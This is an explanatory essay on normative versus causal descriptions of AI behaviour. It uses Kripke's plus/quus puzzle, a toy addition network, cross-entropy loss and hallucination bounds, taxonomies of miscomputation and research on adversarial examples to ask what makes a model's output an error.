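# Normative and causal descriptions of AI behaviour

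## What separates a causal description of AI behaviour from a normative one?

A causal description of an AI system's behaviour explains how the training data, the changes that training made to the system's parameters, and the input produced an output. A normative description judges the output against a standard, with words such as "correct", "mistaken", "justified" or "ought". Everyday talk about AI mixes the two. For example, an engineer who reports that a chatbot "got the prime minister wrong because its training text was two years old" is both judging the answer to be wrong and explaining what caused the error.

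Philosophers of mind and language have argued since the 1950s about whether calling an answer "wrong" reports a fact about the speaker or only what other people want from the speaker. Trained AI systems are a new test case because, while the causes of a person's answer are mostly hidden, anyone who has a neural network's files can read every number that went into its answer. But they can still wonder whether "wrong" refers to anything in those numbers.

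### One wrong sum

Suppose someone trains a small neural network on all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56, until it gives the right total for every one. A user then types "68 + 57" and the network outputs 115. The sum comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) recounts, Kripke used it to ask what could make it true that someone who has never added numbers that large means addition by "plus".

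A causal description of the answer 115 might start with the training pairs, whose largest total was 112, so neither 115 nor 125 was ever a target. The typed characters set off a pattern of activity in the network, which produces its answer one digit at a time from the left. After the first 1, the network gave a second 1 a probability of 0.6 and a 2 a probability of 0.3. The program chose the 1 because it was more likely, and the next digit was 5.

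The normative description, that the network got the sum wrong, is shorter than the causal one. The network answered 115, which is what a schoolchild would get by forgetting to carry the one, but 68 + 57 is 125.

The causal account doesn't contain the verdict, and adding the normative account doesn't make any of it false. Suppose the makers had wanted a model of how pupils go wrong with large numbers, for use in training teachers. The pairs, the internal numbers and the probabilities would all be the same, but 115 would now be the answer they wanted. Their verdict would change even though the causal description of the network would not.

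Verdicts may still depend on causal facts. What the makers wanted is also a fact about the world, and a causal history that included the makers would differ between the two cases. The dispute is over whether any facts about the network itself could determine the verdict.

Real models fail in a similar way. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) further trained several existing language models on addition up to a fixed number of digits, then tested them on longer numbers. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, got 94.44% of sums right within its trained range of 15 digits, 0.10% with numbers one or two digits longer, and none beyond that. Unlike the network in the example, these models had already learned from ordinary text. The collapse is also not inevitable. When the researchers gave another small model explicit information about which digits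 line up in a column, its score on numbers three or four digits longer than those it was trained on rose from zero to 34.20%.

### How training produces an answer

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) outline how neural networks work in terms that require little engineering knowledge. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, and the results are called its activations. In a language model, the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.

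Training starts from weights that do nothing useful and adjusts them example by example. For each example the training program computes a loss, a number that measures how far the output lies from a target. In next-token prediction the usual loss is $L = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. Take the pair "19 + 19 = 38". If the untrained network gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.10, the loss on that digit is 2.30. The program then works out, for every weight $w$, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

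$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. The procedure is called gradient descent. After one step, the digit 3 might have a probability of 0.12 and the loss might be 2.12. The program repeats this over millions or billions of examples.

The loss compares an output with a target, whatever the target is. If the training set had contained "19 + 19 = 28", the same calculation would have pushed the weights towards producing 28. The program never computed a loss for 68 + 57, because that sum was not in the training data, so the network's answer to it is an example of generalisation.

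Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text, often trillions of words of it. It can then continue text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning changes how it responds, first using chosen examples of good replies and then, typically, ratings. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes the common method: people rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and further training adjusts the first model's weights so that its outputs score higher. For sums or computer code, a program that checks the result can supply the reward instead. Either way, the model is no longer being trained to predict text that people happened to write. Raters can reward a reply for being helpful or concise, and also for being true.

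A model's weights don't change during ordinary use, so a user who types "that's wrong" changes only the input to the model's next reply.

A description of AI behaviour is causal if it contains no verdict, however much sophistication it reports. If researchers found a part of the small network that computes the carried digit, "it adds column by column, up to 56" would be a causal description. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the conclusion that a language model only predicts tokens and that any grander description is imprecise. That conclusion overlooks fine-tuning and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does.

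### Three things that go by the name of "norm"

Sometimes "norm" just means what is usual. If a model's training text came largely from careless homework, "115" might follow "68 + 57 =" more often than "125" did. "115" would then be the norm in the data, and a model that reproduced it would have a low loss even though the sum was wrong.

A regularity can become a norm. *Technohybridism* (2026) proposes three marks of this change for patterns of wording that start with machines: people correct departures from the pattern, come to expect it, and write it into rules. In its example from schools, a phrasing is no longer merely frequent once teachers mark down essays that lack it and the marking scheme requires it. All three marks concern how people treat the pattern, so frequency alone never makes it a norm.

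A standard of correctness sorts outputs into right and wrong, whether or not anyone is obliged to produce the right ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on rule-following uses the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. Under the rule "add 2", the continuation 12, 14, 16 is correct and 13, 19, 20 is not. Similarly, under the rule for addition, 125 is the correct answer to 68 + 57 and 115 is not, and this would be true even if nobody ever added anything.

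A requirement is something that someone ought to meet. A standard of correctness does not by itself create one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content* illustrate this with the word "green". The word applies correctly only to green things, but that does not yet imply that anyone ought to use it that way. The "ought" follows if there is a further norm, such as that people ought to speak the truth. Philosophers have long disputed whether meaning something by a word implies an "ought" without such a norm.

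An "ought" about a machine also raises the question of whom it addresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* distinguishes norms for action from norms of being, according to which a certain state of affairs ought to obtain. "The network ought to output 125" is easy to accept as a norm of being, since it would be good if the screen showed 125, and any duty in the matter belongs to the engineers. It is a much stronger claim as a norm for action addressed to the network, because it then places a duty on the network itself.

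### Conforming, being subject, following

In Britain, traffic must keep to the left. A branch that floats down the left side of a flooded street conforms to this rule but isn't subject to it, because traffic law doesn't apply to branches. A drunk driver on the right is subject to the rule but doesn't conform to it. A tourist who keeps left only because she is tailing the car in front is subject to the rule and conforms to it, but she isn't following it, because following a rule means being guided by it.

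Something can violate a norm only if the norm applies to it. Hofweber and colleagues contrast a toaster with a person who holds contradictory beliefs. The person falls short of the norms of rationality, but the toaster doesn't, because those norms never applied to it. We can't tell whether a language model is more like the person or the toaster by counting its contradictions, because counting them as failures already assumes that the norms apply.

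The small network conforms to addition on its 3,249 training sums but not on 68 + 57. It is harder to tell whether it follows addition on any sum, as another experiment by Barman and colleagues illustrates. They gave models an explicit procedure for adding column by column and asked them to write down every intermediate state before the total. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, got 90 sums out of 100 right, but only 24 of those 90 came with a correct sequence of states. Right totals are therefore poor evidence that a model has followed the intended procedure. The model may still have added by some other sound method, because the steps it writes down need not be the computation that produces its answer.

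The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described a middle case, which he called pattern-governed behaviour, between merely conforming to a rule and obeying one that the speaker has in mind. Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, explain it through the way children learn to talk. Adults who know the rules reinforce the right patterns, and the child comes to speak as the rules require because it has mastered those patterns, without yet recognising that the rules have any authority over it. Janović and Babič think a chatbot's output clearly qualifies as pattern-governed, with a learning algorithm in place of the adults, but they doubt that this makes the chatbot a follower of rules, even an implicit one.

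*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a place in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), which concerns artificial agents that develop a signalling code through trial and reward, treats the choice between "follow" and "accord with" as a philosophical commitment that leaves the structural facts unchanged. That seems right for two descriptions of a single system, but it doesn't extend to every pair of systems with the same outputs. A stored table of 3,249 answers and a mechanism that adds column by column both get every training sum right, but only the mechanism contains anything that corresponds to carrying. If following a rule means being guided by it, this difference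 should bear on whether each system follows the rule of addition.

### Whose standard?

A thermometer that reads 19°C in a room at 22°C is wrong by three degrees. But the standard that makes it wrong comes from the people who printed the scale. The liquid behaved as such liquids do, and the same column would read correctly against a different scale.

A beginner at chess moves her rook diagonally. Other people wrote the rules long before she was born, but the standard is also her own in the sense that it applies to her because she sat down to play chess. If she had only been arranging the pieces in a pattern she liked, the same move would not have been a mistake.

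The small network's makers imposed addition on it, and by that standard 115 is wrong. It is less clear whether facts about the network also make addition its own standard. Every training pair agrees with addition, which supports the idea. The weights yield 115, which at the very least doesn't support it, and nobody has found in the network an intention like the one that settled the matter for the chess player. Millière and Buckner mention two things that might give a system's internal states a function: a history of learning that selected them for a job, and the intentions of designers. These lead to different verdicts in the case of the makers who wanted a model of pupils' mistakes. If training made addition the network's own standard, it still gets the sum wrong, as its makers wanted, but if only the makers' wishes count, it makes no mistake.

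Normative descriptions are true of thermometers in one sense. The question whether they are true of learned systems in any further sense has three parts. The first, error, is whether the output 115 is a mistake by any standard of the network's own. The second, justification, is whether the network would have had grounds for outputting 125, or would only have been right by accident. Grounds would give the answer a place in what Sellars called the space of reasons, the system of claims and their justifications. The third part is whether, if the makers add larger sums to the training set and retrain the network until it outputs 125, they have corrected it or only altered it. The answer can be yes for one part and no for another. A thermometer can be in error, and adjusting it repairs it, but nobody expects it to have grounds for its reading.

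Some say that the norms are only ours, and they treat the network as a thermometer with more parts. Hofweber and colleagues argue that training can supply norms. On their account, the goal of pre-training is only to match the data, but fine-tuning for truthfulness can make truth a standard for a model's internal states. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and aims if attributing them to it makes the best sense of what it does, and that a system with beliefs is subject to standards of rationality. Schlangen (2022) argues in *Norm Participation Grounds Language* that norms bind speakers through participation in a practice, where they can appeal to a standard when someone challenges them and can dispute the standard itself. Others would drop the normative words for AI systems and keep only the causal description.

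## What counts as an error in machine learning?

For the engineers who trained the addition network, error was primarily a number, the loss. *Loss* (Campolo, 2025) begins the history of this idea with astronomers who measured the same quantity several times and got different readings. They learned to average the readings, and by "error" they meant the distance between a reading and the unknown true value. The word "loss" appeared in its statistical sense in 1939, when Abraham Wald pointed out that in industrial production one can often express the importance of an error in money.

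The meaning of error changed with Frank Rosenblatt, who introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958. In a later report he defined error as the difference between a machine's response and the "desired" one. By 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had shown that a program could pass this difference backwards through a network's layers and use it to adjust all the weights. Campolo sees Rosenblatt's definition as a shift from uncertainty to norms. Whether a perceptron's response is an error depends on what somebody wants, unlike an astronomer's reading, which is wrong if it doesn't match the star's actual position.

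"Desired" is an odd word for pre-training targets. Developers usually haven't read the text that supplies these targets, let alone wanted the model to repeat it. They want a model that predicts text well, and they choose the loss for that purpose.

### Low loss and truth

Averaged over all the text that a model might meet in training, the loss of $-\ln p$ becomes the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\ln \hat p(x)\right]$$

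Here $p$ is the distribution the text comes from and $\hat p$ is the model's distribution, and no term in the formula represents whether the text is true.

Suppose a corpus contains the words "The capital of Australia is" many times, and that 70% of the time the next word is "Sydney", which is false, and 30% of the time "Canberra", which is true. One model copies these proportions. Another gives "Canberra" a probability of 99% and "Sydney" 1%. Their expected losses, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), are:

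$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.61$$

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.01 + 0.3 \ln 0.99) \approx 3.23$$

The truthful model's loss is more than five times the copier's. If training started from the truthful model, gradient descent would lower the probability of "Canberra" from 99% towards 30%.

An answer gets no advantage from being false, either. A model that gave "Sydney" a probability of 99% would have a loss of about 1.39, which is worse than copying. No model can get below 0.61 on this corpus, so a loss above zero needn't mean that the model can be improved.

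The example assumes that the model can't tell the two kinds of text apart. In a real corpus, the surrounding words might help it do so, because an atlas is more likely than a holiday blog to contain "Canberra". A model that learned this could give the true answer in carefully written texts and keep its loss low. But it would still have learned which texts contain "Canberra", and it would keep predicting "Sydney" for the blogs.

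Some theorists also leave truth out of their definitions. In Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's 2024 framework, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents has some chance of producing. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this leaves no semantic notion of truth. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would be a fact in the corpus above, and a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement, even a true one, that Wikipedia lacks.

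### Why clean data isn't enough

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that, under fairly general conditions, removing false sentences from the corpus won't get rid of false outputs. They divide all plausible strings into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. They then compare the task of generating a string with the task of sorting strings into valid ones and errors, where half the strings to be sorted come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random.

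Any language model can do the sorting, after a fashion: count a string as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of strings that this method sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid?"), the probability that the model generates an error has a lower bound:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

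The middle term is tiny for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know". So if the method misjudges 10% of the strings, the model's error rate will be at least 19% minus $\delta$.

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the strings it puts above the threshold and the total probability of those same strings in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues show that if $\delta$ is not zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower its loss. Training that minimizes the loss should therefore make $\delta$ small, and the lower a model's loss, the less it can avoid the bound through miscalibration.

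Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern, so a model has no basis for inferring one it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong just after pre-training. This reasoning draws on Alan Turing's method of using the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate the probability of things not yet seen.

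A model that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does a question-and-answer database that declines any question it doesn't contain. But they avoid error by departing from the distribution of text that pre-training aims to match. The false birthday is thus what one should expect when training does well at reducing the loss, not a sign that training went wrong.

The theorem is less about truth than its title suggests. $\mathcal{E}$ can be any set of plausible strings absent from the training text, and the examples of errors include a misspelt greeting ("Greatings") as well as wrong birthdays. The theorem describes how often outputs will fall in a set that somebody has marked as errors, but it doesn't explain what makes them errors. It doesn't apply to the corpus about Australia, because most of the sentences in that corpus are false. Kalai and colleagues call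 such cases "garbage in, garbage out" and don't treat them formally, though they expect error rates to be higher there.

Fine-tuning could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know". "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that it often doesn't because the usual tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of being right, so guessing scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

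"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that a test should state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure can expect to gain 0.8 points by answering under the usual scheme, which doesn't penalise wrong answers, but would lose one point on average under the proposed one (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1). Abstaining scores zero under both schemes, so whether the model should guess depends on which one is used. This part of the paper is an argument about incentives. It assumes that developers tune their models to do well on such tests, and it doesn't compare models trained under the two schemes.

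### Did anything malfunction?

Engineers who work on reliable systems usually distinguish between a fault, an error and a failure. A fault is a defect, such as a damaged memory chip. An error is the wrong internal state that results, such as a 0 where there should be a 1. A failure occurs when the system doesn't deliver what it should, as when a till prints the wrong total.

The network that answered 115 failed only if it was supposed to add numbers above 56. Even then, it is hard to find anything wrong besides the answer. The chips worked, and the training program ran as written and computed the right gradients. The weights are exactly what that program produces from those 3,249 sums, so it is hard to call any one of them defective.

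Philosophers of computing have a finer set of terms, which Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero drew up in 2013. They started from Turing's remark that a machine can go wrong in how it functions or in the conclusions it reaches. As Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, summarise the scheme, it has four kinds of miscomputation:

- An operational malfunction is a hardware fault while the program runs.
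- A slip is a fault in the syntax or meaning of the code.
- A mistake is conceptual, for instance when a designer misunderstands what the client wanted.
- A failure is material, for instance when an algorithm carries out a good specification badly.

(Engineers use "failure" more broadly.) Only the first is a failure of execution. The others arise while people design and write the program.

By this scheme, 115 involves a defect of design rather than a malfunction or a slip, because the makers chose training sums that stopped at 56 and hoped for a network that could add any numbers. That diagnosis seems natural, but it places the error in the makers' planning and not yet in the network.

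Dewhurst (2020) argues in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* that machines never miscompute. When a design or program is bad, he says, the mistake belongs to whoever made it, and the machine computes perfectly well with what it has. Hardware faults are a harder case for him. An AND gate outputs a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If wear makes the gate so sensitive that a single high input is enough, it behaves as an OR gate. Dewhurst grants that the gate has malfunctioned but denies that it has miscomputed, because the only rule a component follows is the one embodied in its physical structure. That structure has changed, and the gate now computes OR correctly. If the damage instead stops the device from working at all, it isn't computing and so can't miscompute.

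On this view, the addition network made no error. It correctly computed a function that agrees with addition on every training sum but gives 115 for 68 and 57.

The argument about hardware leaves no basis for calling a computation correct or incorrect. If a device's rule is whatever its structure makes it do, no device could ever break its rule, and "it computed correctly" means only "it did what it did". Dewhurst comes close to admitting this when he writes that a component doesn't follow a rule in the normative sense but only responds causally. So his view is better read as a decision to reserve the word "compute" for causal descriptions than as a finding that machines are always right.

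His argument about design has a different weakness. It shows who is to blame for a bad program, but a program can be wrong even when the blame lies with someone else. A misprinted timetable gives the wrong time for the train, even though the mistake is the printer's fault.

Dewhurst also concedes that a state that misrepresents the world might count as a miscomputation if, as some philosophers hold, a computer must represent something in order to compute at all. He rejects that account of computation, but the question is still open for trained networks. The answer depends on whether training can give an internal state something that it is supposed to represent.

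### Errors in systems that nobody programmed

The 2013 scheme assumes that somebody wrote down what the system should do before anyone wrote the code. A trained model's behaviour comes from its training data instead. Buda and colleagues conclude that a learned model has no functional specification of its own, and that one has to judge the whole system, meaning the training data, the training program and the resulting model.

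There are three kinds of error in machine learning, according to one account. Errors of design are faults in the data or the training program, such as missing data or two settings that don't fit together. Errors of prediction are mismatches between an output and the true answer. On this account, some of these are inevitable, partly because a model only approximates its target from examples and partly because most data contain random influences that nobody measured. The second reason doesn't apply to arithmetic, which contains no noise. Errors of justification occur when a model gives the right answer for a bad reason. For example, one classifier told wolves from dogs by the colour of the background, because the wolves in its training pictures often stood in snow.

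The answer 115 is then an error of prediction, which resulted from an error of design if the data were incomplete. Whether they were incomplete depends on what the network was meant to do. The 3,249 sums are complete for a toy that adds numbers up to 56, but they leave out nearly everything for a device that adds any two whole numbers. The claim that a learned model lacks a specification is also easier to accept for a general chatbot than for this network, whose makers may well have known that they wanted addition before they wrote down any sums. That intention would be a specification, although it was not in the network.

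Buda and colleagues add two kinds of miscomputation that depend on people's purposes. An implementation miscomputation occurs when a system carries out its designers' intentions badly, and an instruction miscomputation occurs when its output conflicts with what the user asked for. Buda and colleagues asked Microsoft's Bing Image Creator for "a person holding a knife", and it produced cartoon characters with wooden spoons. They attribute this to automatic safeguards against violent or biased images, though they had only the output as evidence.

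An output can be one kind of miscomputation without being the other. Because the makers wanted a model of pupils' mistakes, 115 is not an implementation miscomputation, but it is still an instruction miscomputation for a user who wanted the total. The scheme handles such conflicts well, but its verdicts all depend on somebody's purpose or the facts of arithmetic, not on a standard that belongs to the network.

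### Adversarial examples

The addition network went wrong on a sum unlike any it had seen, but image classifiers can go wrong on pictures that look just like ones they get right. In 2014, researchers changed the pixels of a photograph of a panda by amounts too small for people to notice, and a classifier labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

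Many researchers thought adversarial examples were aberrations, perhaps caused by accidental quirks in the training pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For each picture in a training set, they picked another class, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and labelled it as that class. An altered picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example, so nearly every label in the new set looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new classifier on this set alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their proper labels.

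The new classifier learned much that was useful, which should not have happened if the alterations had been meaningless. The table gives its accuracy on unaltered test pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and from a restricted version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
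| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The most striking result is in the last row, where all the dogs, for example, were labelled "cat", so every feature a person can see in the pictures indicated the wrong label. A classifier that relied on those features would have called the test dogs cats and scored close to zero.

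Ilyas and colleagues explain the result by features that predict the label but are easy to disturb. For a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it goes together with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it stays useful after the worst small alteration $\delta$ (here a change to the picture, not the miscalibration above) that an adversary could make:

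$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \, y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

Ears and tails are presumably robust. Ordinary pictures also contain faint patterns that are useful but not robust, and ordinary training does not favour the ears over these patterns. This would also explain why an alteration designed to fool one network often fools others trained separately, since they would have learned the same patterns.

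Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge limits to the finding. Gabriel Goh calculated that a little of the accuracy in the middle row could come from robust features that leaked into the altered pictures. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that carry no useful features, so faint patterns can't explain every adversarial example. But the central result has held up. Buckner (2020) reports in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that researchers who began as sceptics ended up replicating and extending it.

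When a classifier labels an altered photograph of a dog as a cat, it may be responding to a feature that correlates with cats in its training pictures. In that case, the hardware and the training both worked. The error is related to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an aim that fitted its training but not its designers' purpose. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human" phenomenon, since people decided which alterations should make no difference. They are right about the cause, but the classifier's answer is still wrong, because its makers asked it to identify the animal in the photograph, which is a dog.

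Buckner, a philosopher, thinks the debate went too quickly from one extreme to the other. Even if the faint patterns aren't noise, they may not be real features of cats. They could be artefacts, by which he means by-products of the way a system processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact. It can be used to predict where the light source was, but nobody standing in the scene would have seen the flare. The Gibbs phenomenon in engineering is similar. When engineers approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump, which shows where the jump is but misleads about how high the signal goes.

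He leaves open whether the patterns are artefacts or real features that people can't see, like the colours in a bird's plumage that are visible only to animals with a fourth kind of colour receptor. To find out, he suggests tracing which design choices produce which patterns, checking whether very different methods find the same ones, and testing whether acting on a pattern changes anything in the world.

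The cause of adversarial examples is still in dispute. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap and can interfere with one another. If adversaries exploit that interference, at least part of the cause lies in how networks store what they learn, and Buckner's comparison with lens flares looks more apt than it did in 2020.

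Even then, calling the patterns artefacts would go beyond a causal description. Buckner himself points out that what counts as an artefact depends on what people want from the image. For example, the director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled his *Star Trek* film with lens flares, so in that film they are part of the picture rather than artefacts.

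## What determines which rule a trained model follows?

The addition network's 3,249 training sums fit addition, but they also fit countless functions that differ from it only on larger numbers. Kripke used such a function in 1982 to argue that no fact about a person makes it true that she means addition by "plus". If he is right about people, it is hard to see how addition could be the network's own standard.

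### Plus and quus

Kripke called his rival function "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose Jones has never added a number above 56. Every answer she has given is both the sum of the two numbers and the result of quadding them, because the functions differ only when a term is 57 or more. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she has always meant quus by "plus", so she should answer 5 if she wants to keep using the word as before.

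The network's training data leave the same choice open. Its largest training term was 56, so plus and quus give the same target for all 3,249 pairs, and a network that computed quus perfectly would have the same training loss as one that computed plus perfectly. (The network's actual answer, 115, fits neither.)

Kripke admits that the sceptic's suggestion is "absolutely wild". But he thinks that if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false. She might say that she learned a general procedure of lining up the columns, adding each one and carrying. The sceptic can ask the same question about "carry", since all her carrying so far also fits a rule of carrying only when both terms are below 57.

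The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the sceptic grants Jones perfect recall and access to every relevant fact about her mind and behaviour. Kripke argues that if she still can't find the fact that makes "plus" mean addition, there isn't one. Such access is hypothetical for a person, but the network's makers nearly have it for the network. They can read every weight and training pair, and run the network on any sum it accepts.

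A satisfactory answer to the sceptic must distinguish addition from every rival rule, for all numbers, and show why Jones is justified in answering 125. The same problem arises outside arithmetic. Jones's past uses of "green" also fit "grue", which applies to things that are green until some future date and blue afterwards. If no fact can answer the sceptic, nobody means anything by any word, a conclusion Kripke calls "insane and intolerable".

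### Is the rule a disposition?

An obvious reply is that what Jones would say matters as well as what she has said, so she means addition if she is disposed to answer such questions with the sum. Kripke raises three objections to this view.

One problem is that Jones's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before arriving. Another philosopher, Paul Boghossian, answered that it would still be the same sort of glass there, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we wouldn't say she therefore has the potential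 to be world champion. The network has a similar limit. Its weights determine an answer to every sum that fits into its input, including sums that nobody will ever type, but for longer sums the makers would have to build a different network.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions determine what he means by "+", he means a function without carrying, and 28 is correct. The network gets 19 + 19 right but drops the carry in 68 + 57. If its dispositions determine its rule, the rule is whatever function its weights compute, so 115 is correct and the network could never make a mistake. Dewhurst's account of computation had the same result.

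Kripke's remaining objection is that a disposition concerns what Jones will answer, whereas what she means concerns what she should answer. If she means addition, she should say 125 if she wants to be faithful to her meaning, even though she may be too tired to get it. Philosophers disagree about how strong this "should" is, but a disposition doesn't seem to contain one of any strength. Similarly, the network's probabilities don't mark any digit as the right one. The program wrote a 1 as the network's second digit because it had a probability of 0.6, against 0.3 for a 2. If the makers had set the program to draw digits at random in proportion to their probabilities, it would have written a 2 there about three times in ten.

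Barman and colleagues consider whether a language model's probabilities could determine which rule it follows better than a person's dispositions could, since the probabilities apply to new inputs as well as old ones. They answer that nothing guarantees that the probabilities extend correctly beyond the training inputs. Running the model on new inputs would show how it behaves on them, but not whether that behaviour is correct.

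### Kripke on machines

Kripke argued that a calculating machine is no easier a case than Jones, even though its workings seem to embody addition. A real machine is finite, and it can break down when its wires melt or its gears slip. Whether a slipped gear counts as a breakdown depends, he argued, on what the designer meant the machine to compute. If another designer had wanted the gear to slip at that point, the same machine would be working perfectly for him. So the machine alone doesn't determine which function it computes, and if one asks the designer, the sceptic will ask what the designer means by "addition".

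Likewise, whether the network's answer of 115 is a failure or a success depends on what its makers wanted. But less of a trained network is designed than of Kripke's machine. The designer of a mechanical calculator also designs the part that carries. The network's makers wrote a training program and chose the sums, and the program set the weights. The makers had intentions about what the whole network should do, but probably none about any particular weight.

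### Replies to the sceptic

Jared Warren proposed in 2020 to count only what a speaker does in normal conditions, when nothing interferes with her thinking. On this view, Jones means addition if she nearly always answers with the sum when sober and rested, and her share of wrong answers approaches zero as she answers more questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia's objection is that someone who means a different function could also meet these conditions by repeatedly making mistakes. To exclude that case, Warren would have to add that Jones means addition in normal conditions, which is what he set out to explain.

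Nothing had interfered with the network when it answered 115, and the same weights will give 115 every time. Results from real models also suggest that errors can become more common as the numbers get longer. After further training on sums of up to 30 digits, Lucie-7B, an open multilingual model, got 98.60% right within that range, 13.60% with one or two more digits and 2.29% with three or four more. By Warren's test, the network probably doesn't mean addition. Training on larger addition sums would lead it to answer 125, but training on larger quus sums would lead it to answer 5. Anyone who says its conditions are ideal only after the first kind of training has therefore already chosen addition.

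The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1983 that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means doing something different. He concluded that addition is the more natural function, and that a speaker means the more natural candidate when her use leaves the choice open. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Crispin Wright objects that people know what they mean without working out which hypothesis about their past use is simplest. Wright's objection has little force when Lewis's reply is applied to the network rather than to Jones, because nobody assumes that the network has such self-knowledge.

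But naturalness can only decide between rules that fit equally well. The function that the weights compute fits everything the network does, whereas addition doesn't fit 115. Calling addition the network's rule therefore means accepting a worse fit in exchange for a simpler rule, and Lewis's reply to the quus puzzle includes no standard for how much worse the fit may be.

A rule that people find simple may also not be easy for a model to learn. When Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, information about which digits line up in a column, its accuracy on numbers one or two digits longer than those in its training examples rose from zero to 72.85%. The information included no procedure for carrying. They conclude that such a bias, which in this case they chose themselves, largely determines how the model generalises from its examples.

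Hannah Ginsborg argues that someone means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to answer in certain ways and takes those answers to be appropriate. Similarly, a child might feel that 12 is the appropriate continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 before she could state any rule. Ginsborg treats this sense of appropriateness as primitive, more basic than grasping a rule. She also treats it as natural rather than a product of social convention, so the lack of a community wouldn't by itself prevent a machine from meaning something by a word.

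The small network has nothing that looks like such an attitude. Its probability of 0.6 measures how strongly it favours a digit, not whether it takes the digit to be appropriate. A chatbot is a harder case because a user can ask it whether 115 is right. If it says yes, we would still have to explain why this further output amounts to taking 115 to be appropriate. If it does, 115 becomes correct for the chatbot, which brings back the problem of error. Ginsborg's critics similarly object that a pattern of answers a person finds appropriate still fits more than one function.

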